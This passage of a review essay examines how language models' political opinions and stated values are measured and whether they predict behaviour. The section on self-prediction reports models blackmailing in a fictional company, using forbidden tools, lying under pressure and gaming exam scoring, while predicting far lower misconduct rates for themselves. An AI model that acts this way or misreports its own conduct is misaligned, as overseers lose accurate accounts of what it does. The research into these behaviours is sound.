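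That disagreement is about what even-handedness means, and it could change Llama's score even if neither grader favours a related model. The check is also weaker because Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both graders, since Sonnet's grades came from token probabilities and GPT-5's from its written answer.

### Comparing the methods step by step

A method can resemble real use at some steps but not others, so it makes little sense to give direct questions, stance rating and article choice a single realism score each.

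| Method | Step | Resemblance to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Asking for a view in the model's own words | Close |
| Direct question | Requiring one of several lettered options | Distant |
| Stance rating | Asking for a description of a person | Close |
| Stance rating | Labelling the attitude of whoever wrote it | Distant |
| Article choice | Asking for an article from one party's side | Fairly close |
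| Article choice | Choosing the preferred article | Distant for users, closer for systems that select text |

How realistic a direct question is depends more on its format than on its directness. "What do you think of a wealth tax?" would fit easily among the prompts in the logs, but not if it were followed by four options and an instruction to reply with a letter.

Buyl and colleagues' request to "tell me about" a politician is also ordinary, so stance rating has the most natural starting point of the three. The rating that follows is artificial, but that matters less because the rating only measures the description.

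Article choice begins with a request for something like "a Republican article" about a wealth tax. Real users also ask for one-sided writing, and by Chalkidis's counts, about half of the writing requests in his logs (109 of 216) already took a side on the issue. But users generally want to argue for or against something, and a Republican article about a wealth tax is a vaguer assignment than a letter opposing one.

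Few users will ask a model which of two articles it wrote it prefers. But companies use models to rank search results, choose news stories and judge other models' replies, and a model that prefers one party's articles could distort all of these. Kennedy and colleagues' experiment only approximates that work. A system that selects news would normally receive articles by many writers and a criterion such as relevance, whereas each model in the experiment received two articles it had written and was simply asked which it preferred. A closer test would use published articles and the instructions of a real news service.

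For all three methods, the test setting can differ from ordinary use even when the prompt is realistic, because programming interfaces usually lack a public chatbot's web search, safety filters and personalisation. Of the studies described here, only Huang and colleagues' used conversations from the finished product.

### What realism costs

A good argument for questionnaires is that they give every model the same question about every issue, whereas nobody controls what real users ask. If Claude sounds warmer about immigration than about taxes, the people asking about immigration may have been friendlier. Many users also reveal their own politics, and a model that goes along with them will appear to share their views. Real prompts can also be scarce. When Chalkidis divided his by issue, type of request and user's stance, most of the 54 groups held fewer than 20 prompts.

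Researchers can control a test without using multiple-choice questions. They can send the same real prompts to every model, which makes comparisons between models fair even if the prompts aren't representative. They can also keep the requests natural and vary one thing at a time. Lim and Röttger, in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, took 60 issues from American and Chinese news outlets and made 36,000 realistic writing prompts in parallel English and Chinese versions. This let them control the issue and the language without turning the prompts into survey questions.

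Templates can also give less control than they appear to. Chalkidis designed his to be neutral, but the phrases inserted in their gaps pushed the replies to one side. Having another model write the prompts creates a different problem, because they reflect that model's idea of how people talk. Some of Claude's prompts referred to "the war" without saying which one, and Chalkidis had to have them fixed.

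For some groups, real prompts could show whether the templates or Claude's prompts are the better substitute. Seven of the 54 groups had more than 50 real prompts, all from neutral users. The templates and Claude's prompts gave very different results in three of those seven: information about climate change (104 prompts), information about the war in Ukraine (82) and opinions about that war (86). Sending those 272 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and scoring the replies in the same way would cost very little. If the replies leaned as far as the replies to the templates did, Claude's prompts would be the misleading set, even though they sound more natural.

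## Whether measured opinions predict what models do

Even if a prompt is copied from a chat log, the result shows only how the model replied to that prompt. For ecological validity, the result must also hold for replies that nobody has collected yet.

One way to test this is to check whether models with higher measured support for a wealth tax also favour it more in their replies to ordinary requests.

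A researcher can also test a single model by asking for its view of 50 policies, then checking whether it writes most warmly about those it rated highest. A newspaper that already uses a model needs this test to learn which topics to watch, but it would need a comparison across models to choose between them.

A high correlation between a model's stated views and its writing can still be misleading, because it may reflect opinions that all models share. If every model supports clean rivers and writes warmly about them, another model's stated views will match a model's writing just as well as that model's own.

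### Asking models about their own conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar designed their tests around that problem. They asked models to predict their own behaviour, rather than state opinions, and compared the predictions with what the models did. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the leading models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 12 entries in total.

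The nine behaviours included favouring some demographic groups in decisions about loans and parole, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, and blackmail in a fictional company. They also included answering exam questions correctly and transferring an airline customer to a human agent.

Blandfort and Pawar measured each behaviour in several conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an academic subject. The model answered 20 questions on the subject, the user disputed its correct answers, and the score was the share of those answers it abandoned. The researchers also asked the model in how many out of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 for every subject, so its predictions could not show in which subjects it was most likely to change its answers. Ranking the subjects by the other models' average behaviour, without using Llama's predictions,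 gave a correlation of +0.37 with Llama's own behaviour.

The table shows averages over all the models and behaviours. Blandfort and Pawar counted a constant answer such as Llama's as a correlation of zero.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given a description | +0.16 |
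| Its choice of the situation, out of two, where it would be likelier to act that way | +0.22 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Asking the model to choose between two situations worked better than asking it for a rate, possibly because choosing did not require it to admit to anything. Showing it the exact questions also helped, but it did no better when the question was about itself than when it was about AI agents in general. Its answers fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

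The general question's higher correlation in the second row is probably due to the wording. When Blandfort and Pawar also removed "you" from the description of the situation, in a check on only the six smaller models, the correlations were +0.07 for the model itself and +0.06 for AI agents in general. This suggests that asking a model about itself adds nothing over asking about AI in general.

A model can only show self-knowledge where its behaviour differs from other models'. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was particular to one model as

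1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measured behaviour would allow. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, the share would be 1 − (0.6/0.9)² ≈ 0.56. It was about 0.04 for exam questions, where models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules. The failure to predict exam results therefore reveals little about self-knowledge. The failure on the airline task is more informative, although each model had only seven test conditions there.

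The three leading models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest advantage. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that kind of behaviour. It also changed the behaviour, so some of the new self-descriptions were already out of date when training ended.

### Understating harm

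On average, the models' predictions about themselves were 19 percentage points below the measured rates. The gap reached 42 points in the test of forbidden tools, where every model predicted that it would not use one in any scenario.

Blandfort and Pawar compared these answers with answers about AI agents in general. On the six behaviours that count as misconduct, the models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves. Their predictions for themselves can fall further when the question spells out the misconduct. Given a vague description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would game an exam's scoring 75% of the time. When the question explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for extra points, its prediction fell to zero.

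Asking about AI agents in general, rather than about the model itself, removes much of the flattering bias but doesn't make the predicted rates more accurate. The average error was 27 points for the general answers and 25 for the answers about the model itself. For gaming the exam, the models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

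### Reliable answers that predict almost nothing

The models' predictions were stable. When Blandfort and Pawar split repeated answers into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95. Random variation can't explain the near-zero correlation with behaviour, because the highest correlation that noise allows is

√(reliability of the answers × reliability of the behaviour).

Blandfort and Pawar discarded behavioural measurements with a reliability below 0.5. Even at that minimum, answers with a reliability of 0.8 could correlate with behaviour at up to √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63, far above +0.04.

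Answers can be reliable without predicting behaviour if a model gives the same answer to everything, as Llama did, or repeats a general picture of how AI assistants behave, which it could learn from text about them. The models may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. When asked what it would do, a model often stated a rule, such as that it would not lie, and put the rate at zero. In a check with the six smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the final question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about AI agents in general and nothing else had changed.

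A model's statement that it gives balanced accounts of a wealth tax could likewise repeat a rule from its training. This is only an analogy, because none of the nine behaviours was a political opinion.

Smolin and Wilder got much better predictions by asking models directly for a probability, but they used one answer about a medical case or a party game to predict other answers about the same case or game. Blandfort and Pawar used a model's description of its conduct to predict how often it would act that way, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

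### Two list experiments compared

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, in which the model reports only how many of several things it would do, on the six smaller models and four of the behaviours. The estimates' correlation with behaviour averaged 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10). Chupilkin, by contrast, used lists to find approval of torture and other practices that two models did not express when asked directly.

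The studies measured different things. Chupilkin estimated how often a model agreed with a statement, while Blandfort and Pawar checked whether the estimates were higher where the behaviour was more common. A list can succeed at the first and fail at the second, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Direct answer | List estimate | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 30% | 10% |
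| B | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| D | 0% | 30% | 40% |

The list experiment revealed admissions that direct questions missed, but the correlation between its results and behaviour is exactly zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved of mass surveillance only in the list experiment, and Chupilkin did not test whether the model would be more willing to help someone design a surveillance system.

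The subject of the statements may also matter. "Torture can sometimes be justified" is a claim about the world, so a model can accept it without admitting to misconduct. The other lists were about the model's own misconduct, and a model that generally denies misconduct may also leave it out of the count.

The studies also had no models in common, and ways of getting past one model's denials seem not to work on others. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's side experiments, asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time produced a correlation of about +0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick on forbidden tools, but only denials or noise on the other models. Approvals in two of Chupilkin's three models are therefore poor evidence about other models.

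Low statistical power is the least convincing explanation. Suppose the true rates vary between situations with a standard deviation of 0.15 and each list estimate has a standard error of 0.10, which is plausible for lists run 100 times each. Noise would then limit the correlation to about 0.15/√(0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.83. That much noise would weaken a real correlation but wouldn't eliminate it across six models.

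### Questionnaire answers and advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched questions and behaviour more closely. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and turned them into statements about advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset at someone do this. Twenty-five models rated how far they agreed with the resulting 155 statements.

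For each statement, a model wrote short requests for advice in which one action fitted the statement and the other went against it. Three people had to agree that a request was a real dilemma and that the actions pointed in opposite directions, which left 2,262 requests. Ten people then chose the better action for each. To check the reviewers, the researchers paired 100 requests with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

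The tested models replied in their own words but were instructed to give a single recommendation in no more than two sentences. Without that instruction, most of them often hedged, so the behaviour measured here is what a user gets by insisting on a clear answer.

The researchers compared models' advice with their questionnaire answers using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model may follow the obvious norm when nearly everyone agrees, whatever its usual tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. Questionnaire scores also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice.

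The contrast on impulsiveness is less decisive than it looks, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale need not correspond to giving impulsive advice half the time, and different dilemmas would have produced a different percentage. The failure to rank the models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the midpoints fall. Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked each model separately and found that stronger agreement with a statement did not consistently go with more advice that fitted it. For some traits the relationship was negative. They chart these relationships without giving correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how close to zero they were.

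Even on dilemmas that split people about evenly, repeated advice from the same model agreed more than 91% of the time on average. The models therefore had consistent tendencies that the questionnaires could have predicted but mostly did not.

### Choices that do not motivate

Having a model choose between outcomes is another way to measure what it favours. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including political policies. They fitted a score to each outcome so that a larger gap between two scores meant a more predictable choice. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and 92.1% of those about policies.

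The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, a sponsor promised that if the entry won, it would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models, which was not shown the promise, judged the entries written for high-ranked outcomes better 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Simply urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the panel could detect better work.

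A model can thus consistently choose one policy over another without working harder for it. However, effort is only one kind of behaviour, and the experiment did not test whether the model would favour that policy when writing an article. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may predict behaviour best when the later task also involves favouring something.

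The response format can also change how well stated values predict choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with the choices they made in dilemmas. When the models could answer neutrally about their values, the correlation with forced choices improved substantially, because the researchers could exclude weak preferences. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, they often did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A link between stated values and behaviour found with forced choices may therefore disappear when models are free not to choose.

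*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also had partial success in predicting models' final moves in games from preferences they had shown in earlier questions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. For the partner's payoff and the environmental outcome, the size of the error varied by game and model.

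### Testing answers that have no key

A prediction test needs some behaviour to predict, which may not be available. Economists face a similar problem when they ask how much people would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. They can't verify the amount people give, so they check whether it changes when it should. Alexander and Kling (2026) applied this approach to six language models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*.

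The models advised an imaginary household on whether to vote for cleaner water in return for a yearly tax. One test was whether support fell as the tax rose. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote every time in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 5's support fell to zero at that tax.

Another test compared policies with larger policies that contain them. A policy for a whole region that includes the household's local river basin should be worth at least as much as the same policy for the local basin alone. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five out of eight. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a value of $1,620 for the local basin and $919 for the region that contained it.

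A model can pass the test without its amounts being right. Sonnet 5's amounts were about four times what people had been willing to pay in the original survey, and Terra's were about six times. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income. They did not test whether the models would act on their answers, because the models never have to pay the amounts they give.

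The same reasoning suggests some tests for self-evaluation:

| Procedure | Change to the text | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stance rating | Add a criticism to a description of a politician | The rating falls or stays the same |
| Stance rating | Replace the politician's name with an invented one | The rating stays the same |
| Article choice | Put an obvious factual error in the article the model preferred | The model picks that article less often |
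| Article choice | Swap the party names but leave the policies alone | The model stays with the same policies |

The first test is the closest to the comparison of river basins. Suppose one description of a finance minister mentions that critics blamed her wealth tax for driving away investment, and a second keeps all the criticism in the first and adds that she misled parliament about the tax's cost. The model shouldn't rate the second description's writer as more favourable to her. A model that rates every text "neutral" would pass this test, just as a model that votes yes at every price never appears to prefer the smaller policy. The test therefore also needs an edit so large that the rating has to change, such as replacing all the praise with criticism.

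No such simple rule links an article's political strength to a model's choice. A model that mildly favours a wealth tax might reasonably prefer a moderate article to a fiercer one, so making an article more partisan could make the model either more or less likely to choose it. Errors are easier to interpret because nobody should want more of them. A researcher could add errors one at a time to the article the model prefers and count how many it takes before the model switches to the other. That count would measure the strength of the preference, much as the highest tax people would accept measures how much they value a cleaner river. If the model never switched, it would probably be responding to something other than what the article said, such as the order in which the articles appeared or the name of a party.

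### Checking self-evaluation against behaviour

These tests can detect an incoherent measurement, but a coherent measurement may still fail to predict anything. Neither Buyl and colleagues, in their study of stance rating, nor Kennedy and colleagues, in their study of article choice, checked their scores against the models' behaviour in other tasks.

Blandfort and Pawar's results are also a reason for caution about self-evaluation, which seems to have an advantage over asking a model about itself because it starts from something the model wrote. The researchers had another model invent scenarios from a description of each behaviour, then watched how the tested model acted in them. Its conduct in these scenarios correlated at only +0.14 with its conduct in the original tests, except for blackmail and similar misconduct, where the correlation was +0.56, higher than for any other method. A model's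 behaviour in one setting can predict its behaviour in another, but only if the settings share whatever brings out that behaviour.

Models also had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour from a record of it. Blandfort and Pawar showed models how they had behaved in some conditions and asked them to predict their behaviour in the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was +0.19, compared with +0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records as an outsider. This is another reason to include outside assessors in any test of self-evaluation.

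For stance rating, a researcher could take a model's scores for 200 politicians and later ask the model to summarise a scandal involving each one or draft a speech introducing them. Outside assessors would score the warmth of the new texts. The researcher would have to allow for the warmth that all models share.

Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.70 with the warmth of the later texts, which looks impressive. Suppose also that the average warmth of other models' texts about the same people correlates at 0.80 with both. The correlation left after accounting for the other models is

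(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.80²)] = 0.06/0.36 ≈ 0.17.

Most of the apparent success would come from the politicians' reputations.

Article choice would be easier to check because Kennedy and colleagues' models had already written an article on each topic without being assigned a side. Outside assessors could score the slant of those articles and see whether a model chose the Democratic article more often on topics where the article it wrote without an assigned side leaned towards the Democrats.

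Measured opinions should be compared with behaviour across topics within each model. With seven models, a correlation across models would have to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance. Within one model, a correlation of 0.15 would be enough, even if the 1,000 topics were so similar that they were only as informative as 250 unrelated ones.

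## Differences between models and between topics

A newspaper choosing between two models may read that one is further to the left than the other. That gap could be a real difference between the models, or it could come from how a researcher measured them. To find out, the researcher can measure both models again with a different method. A real difference should keep its direction, though its size may change because methods use different scales.

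Suppose that a model's score for supporting a wealth tax is

score = *m* + *k* + *f* + noise,

where *m* is the model's own tendency, *k* is what the method adds to every model's score, and *f* is what it adds to this model in particular. Leaving out the noise, the difference between models A and B is

(*m*_A − *m*_B) + (*f*_A − *f*_B).

The term *k* cancels when two models are compared, so a questionnaire that pushes every model to the left by the same amount can still rank them fairly. The term *f* remains because it differs between models. If model A refuses to pick from lettered options and model B always complies, part of the gap between them comes from the answer format. Switching to essays replaces *f* with a different format effect, and a gap that depended on the lettered options will shrink or reverse.

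### Noise and answering habits

A gap also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic scored the long-term effects of 40 American presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs of the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Different configurations differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for two settings of Claude Opus 5, which differed by 0.38. Most of the gaps between configurations were therefore larger than the variation between runs.

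A chatbot can also change while keeping its name. Mistral's interface changed in the middle of the month, and answers it gave 25 days apart differed by about 1.0 point, more than any two chatbots differed on the same day. Researchers comparing models should therefore question them at the same time.

A model's answering habits can look like political views. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test in 300 combinations of language, wording and answer order. They calculated that a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10. Averaging its scores over the original and reversed answer orders would move it to the centre and make it look moderate.

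The smallest Gemma landed near the centre, but it was barely responding to the content of the propositions. Its answers pointed left on 50% of the economic propositions, the rate expected from guessing, compared with 71% for the largest Gemma. This may partly explain the finding in *Large Means Left* (2025) that political bias increases with a model's size.

Two studies using different methods got different results for how Google's Gemini compares politically with other models. Buyl and colleagues found it more progressive than other American models in its descriptions of public figures. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models' summaries of 1,018 political events with coverage by left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. All four were mostly neutral, but Gemini leaned to the right of the others. The two studies may have tested different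 versions of Gemini, so both results could be correct. Neither is a good basis for calling Gemini progressive or conservative in general.

### The Swiss questionnaire and referendums

Barmettler made a much bigger change to the method than rewording a question. He had 66 models answer the Smartvote questionnaire, and nine vote on 48 real referendums after reading official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main German version, which left eight models to compare.

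For each model, Barmettler calculated how often it agreed with each of six parties, then correlated that agreement with the parties' order from left to right. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily towards the right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and the correlation rose for all eight models. From the questionnaire to the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, but agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6. On the referendums, most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Some of the fall in agreement came from replacing four answer options with two, but that alone shouldn't change which parties a model agrees with most.

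The left lean therefore did not carry over to the referendums. To test whether the differences between models did, Barmettler compared each model's left-right position on the questionnaire with how much more it agreed with the Social Democrats than with the right-wing SVP on the referendums. The rank correlation was −0.25 (*p* = 0.55).

With eight models, this is very weak evidence. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting the correlation to Fisher's *z*, a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

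*z* = ½ ln[(1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25)] ≈ −0.26, with a standard error of 1/√(8 − 3) ≈ 0.45.

The interval for *z* is −0.26 ± 0.88, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.81 and +0.55. The models furthest left on the questionnaire could strongly tend to be furthest right on referendums, or they could tend to stay on the left. The study did not establish a relation or prove that there is none.

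The 66 models also differed little on the questionnaire's main left-right dimension. They varied less than the members of parliament did within four of the six parties. When models are this close together, small errors can change their order.

### Why the lean might disappear

Barmettler suggests that models accept progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less often without becoming more conservative. This explanation fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, the two models that voted no on most proposals. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. Mistral's figures were 78% and 88%. The explanation is less convincing for the other six models, which voted yes on 45 to 65% of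 the referendums in German.

The models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memory can't explain the shift towards the centre, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a vote will match. But a model that always repeats the result agrees with each party as often as that party wins, so it will look centrist if centrist parties usually win. Barmettler also compared referendums held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant difference, but this was a weak check for memory because the two models whose figures he gives had only eight later referendums each.

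The questionnaire and the referendums also covered different subjects. On the questionnaire, the models leaned significantly left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. A different mix of issues could therefore produce a different lean. Turning each referendum into a questionnaire item, with the same answer options, would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of asking for a vote.

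Making a question concrete evidently does not always bring models to the centre. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes with those of real parties and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies, along with a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties. All five of Vasilyev's configurations gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. Claude Opus 5 helped select these actions, and they may really have had different effects, so the scores don't prove bias.

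*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean must exist because so many studies report one, even though many of those studies have poor methods. The number of studies is persuasive only if their methods have different faults. If most of them use questionnaires that push every model to the left, the studies will agree whether or not the models lean left elsewhere. The shared push *k* in the equation above cancels when researchers compare models, but not when they ask where models stand as a group.

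### The effect of language

The table shows how five of Barmettler's models voted in Switzerland's four national languages.

| Model | Same vote in all four languages | Yes: German | Yes: French | Yes: Italian | Yes: Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
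| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Grok voted no far more often than GPT-5.4 in every language. Mistral also voted no much more often than GPT-5.4 in German and French, but not in Romansh, where 82% of its votes were yes. That percentage comes from only about 28 votes, because Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. If every refusal counted as a no, its share of yes votes would be about 48%, close to GPT-5.4's.

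The gap between a model's German and French answers did not correlate significantly with the gap between Switzerland's German-speaking and French-speaking cantons (−0.23, *p* = 0.11). Barmettler concludes that the models process the languages differently rather than reflecting the politics of their speakers.

The size of language's effect varies between studies as well as between models. In *Large Means Left*, translating a German voting questionnaire into English changed two Llama 2 models' agreement with parties by 5.7 and 6.6 percentage points on average. Debevc and colleagues found that language often moved positions on the Political Compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points. These shifts are small on a 20-point scale, and they rarely changed the order of the political roles the researchers told the models to play.

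### Ten models on twenty subjects

In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025), Kour, Nakash and colleagues at IBM changed the method less drastically. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions on 20 subjects, from abortion to sport, with 12 to 38 questions on each. The models could refuse any question. They answered first directly, then after writing out their reasoning, and finally after reconsidering that reasoning.

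On subjects with two opposing sides, a strong answer scored −1 or +1, a mild one −0.5 or +0.5, and a neutral one 0. Kour and colleagues measured how opinionated a model was by averaging the absolute values of its scores, counting refusals as 0, so a model with strong views in either direction gets a high result.

| Model | Answering directly | After reasoning | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
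| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Llama 3.3 was the most opinionated of the ten models under all three prompts. DeepSeek 3 was much more opinionated than GPT-4o when they answered directly, but slightly less so after reasoning. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 29 kept the same order between direct answers and reasoning, 11 reversed it, and five were tied under one of the two prompts. Reasoning also narrowed the range between models from 0.43 to 0.25, so much of the original spread depended on how the models answered.

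GPT-4o's score probably rose because it refused less often. The two GPT models refused more often than any others when they answered directly, but much less often after reasoning. A refusal counted as 0, so fewer refusals would raise the score even if the model's views stayed the same.

Newer models were more opinionated than older ones from the same company in all four available pairs, under all three prompts. Holding across the prompts is a narrow test, though, because the questions and answer options never changed. One pair also compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one, so size may matter more than age.

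Llama 3.3's lead is also questionable because the model drafted the survey, which the researchers then edited. It may have written questions that are easy for it to answer firmly.

### What extra reasoning changed

Reasoning made four of the ten models less opinionated and six more opinionated, though Kour and colleagues had hoped it would make models more neutral. Repeated answers also became less alike. Nine of the ten models were less reliable after reconsidering than when they answered directly, although most of the declines were small.

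Some of the changes had little to do with opinions on the topic. When asked how much climate change would affect its life, Llama 3.3 first answered "significantly". When it reconsidered, it said that it was a digital assistant and chose the opposite end of the scale. The scoring counts this as a move away from environmentalism, but the only change was in whether Llama treated the question as applying to it.

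The prompts may also have encouraged some opinions. To show the format, they included a sample question about raising taxes on high earners, with the answer "yes, slightly". In the prompt for reconsidering, the sample answer changed to "yes, significantly", with economic inequality as the reason. The researchers meant the examples to be unrelated to the survey, but the survey covers socialism and capitalism. All the models saw the same examples, so comparisons between models are safer than claims about which way they all lean.

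Kour and colleagues found that more opinionated models were less consistent, with a correlation of about −0.9, but their formula for consistency makes some of that relationship likely. They calculated consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's scores across the questions on a subject, so a model that is neutral on everything scores a perfect 1, while a model with strong views has more room to vary.

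### Declared and measured views

Kour and colleagues also asked the models which side they aligned with, using one question for each two-sided subject, such as women's rights versus gender conservatism. The possible answers were either side, neutral, or declining to answer. Most models' answers were closer to the centre than their answers to the detailed questions, and understated their progressive lean in particular.

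The format may explain part of the gap. A model with a mild lean could reasonably call itself neutral when the only other options are the two sides, whereas the longer survey let it agree mildly. Both measurements also use direct questions, so the study compares general statements with specific ones and doesn't test what the models would write in an article.

A result from Debevc and colleagues suggests another explanation. When they told the largest Gemma to answer as a centrist, the share of strong answers on economic propositions fell from 61 to 21%, but the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64%. The model's version of a centrist gave milder forms of its usual answers. A model with that notion of the centre could sincerely describe itself as neutral, in the sense that the description would fit that notion.

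### Where models agree and where they refuse

The subject often mattered more than the model. In this selection from Kour and colleagues' results, a negative average favours the side named first.

| Subject | Range of the ten models' averages | Lowest share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ inclusion or restriction | −0.91 to −0.65 | 62% |
| Women's rights or gender conservatism | −0.88 to −0.46 | 56% |
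| Environment or industry | −0.82 to −0.37 | 66% |
| Abortion: pro-choice or pro-life | −1.00 to −0.19 | 9% |
| Secularism or religion | −0.81 to −0.12 | 28% |
| Socialism or capitalism | −0.29 to −0.05 | 74% |
| Free speech or social harmony | −0.15 to +0.16 | 55% |

All ten models favoured LGBTQ+ inclusion more strongly than any of them favoured socialism. The models appear to differ most on abortion and religion, but these topics have the lowest response rates in the table. GPT-4 Turbo's −1.00 on abortion, the most pro-choice score possible, comes from the 9% of questions it did not refuse. If refusals counted as neutral, its average would be −1.00 × 0.09 = −0.09, the least pro-choice of the ten, and the gap between the highest and lowest models would shrink from 0.81 to 0.31.

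An average near zero can also have different causes. The models mostly gave weak answers on individualism. On free speech, they took strong positions on individual questions, but in opposite directions, so the positions largely cancelled out. If the models write as they answer, a newspaper using them could expect fairly bland articles about individualism and unpredictable ones about free speech.

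### Everyday dilemmas and contentious issues

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang compared small models' answers to everyday dilemmas with their answers to contentious questions. They tested five model families, before and after post-training. The everyday set has 1,360 dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The contentious set has 63 questions from OpinionQA on subjects such as crime and automation.

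For short answers, the model chose between two actions, each with a list of values, such as honesty or privacy. Nair and Wang scored the values with TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team games. The values behind the chosen action gained points as the winning team, and those behind the rejected action lost points. For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its strongest values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

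Before post-training, the values a model favoured in its short answers correlated very little with those it favoured in its long ones. Post-training modestly improved the match. The poor match before post-training may be weak evidence about a model's values, because such models are bad at following instructions, and the long answers reveal preferences only if the model orders its arguments as requested.

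The contentious questions have no pairs of actions with listed values, so the short answers covered only the everyday dilemmas. The comparison between topics therefore uses only long answers. These agreed better with one another on everyday dilemmas than on contentious issues, both across different lengths and across repeated answers of the same length. Post-training helped more reliably on the everyday dilemmas.

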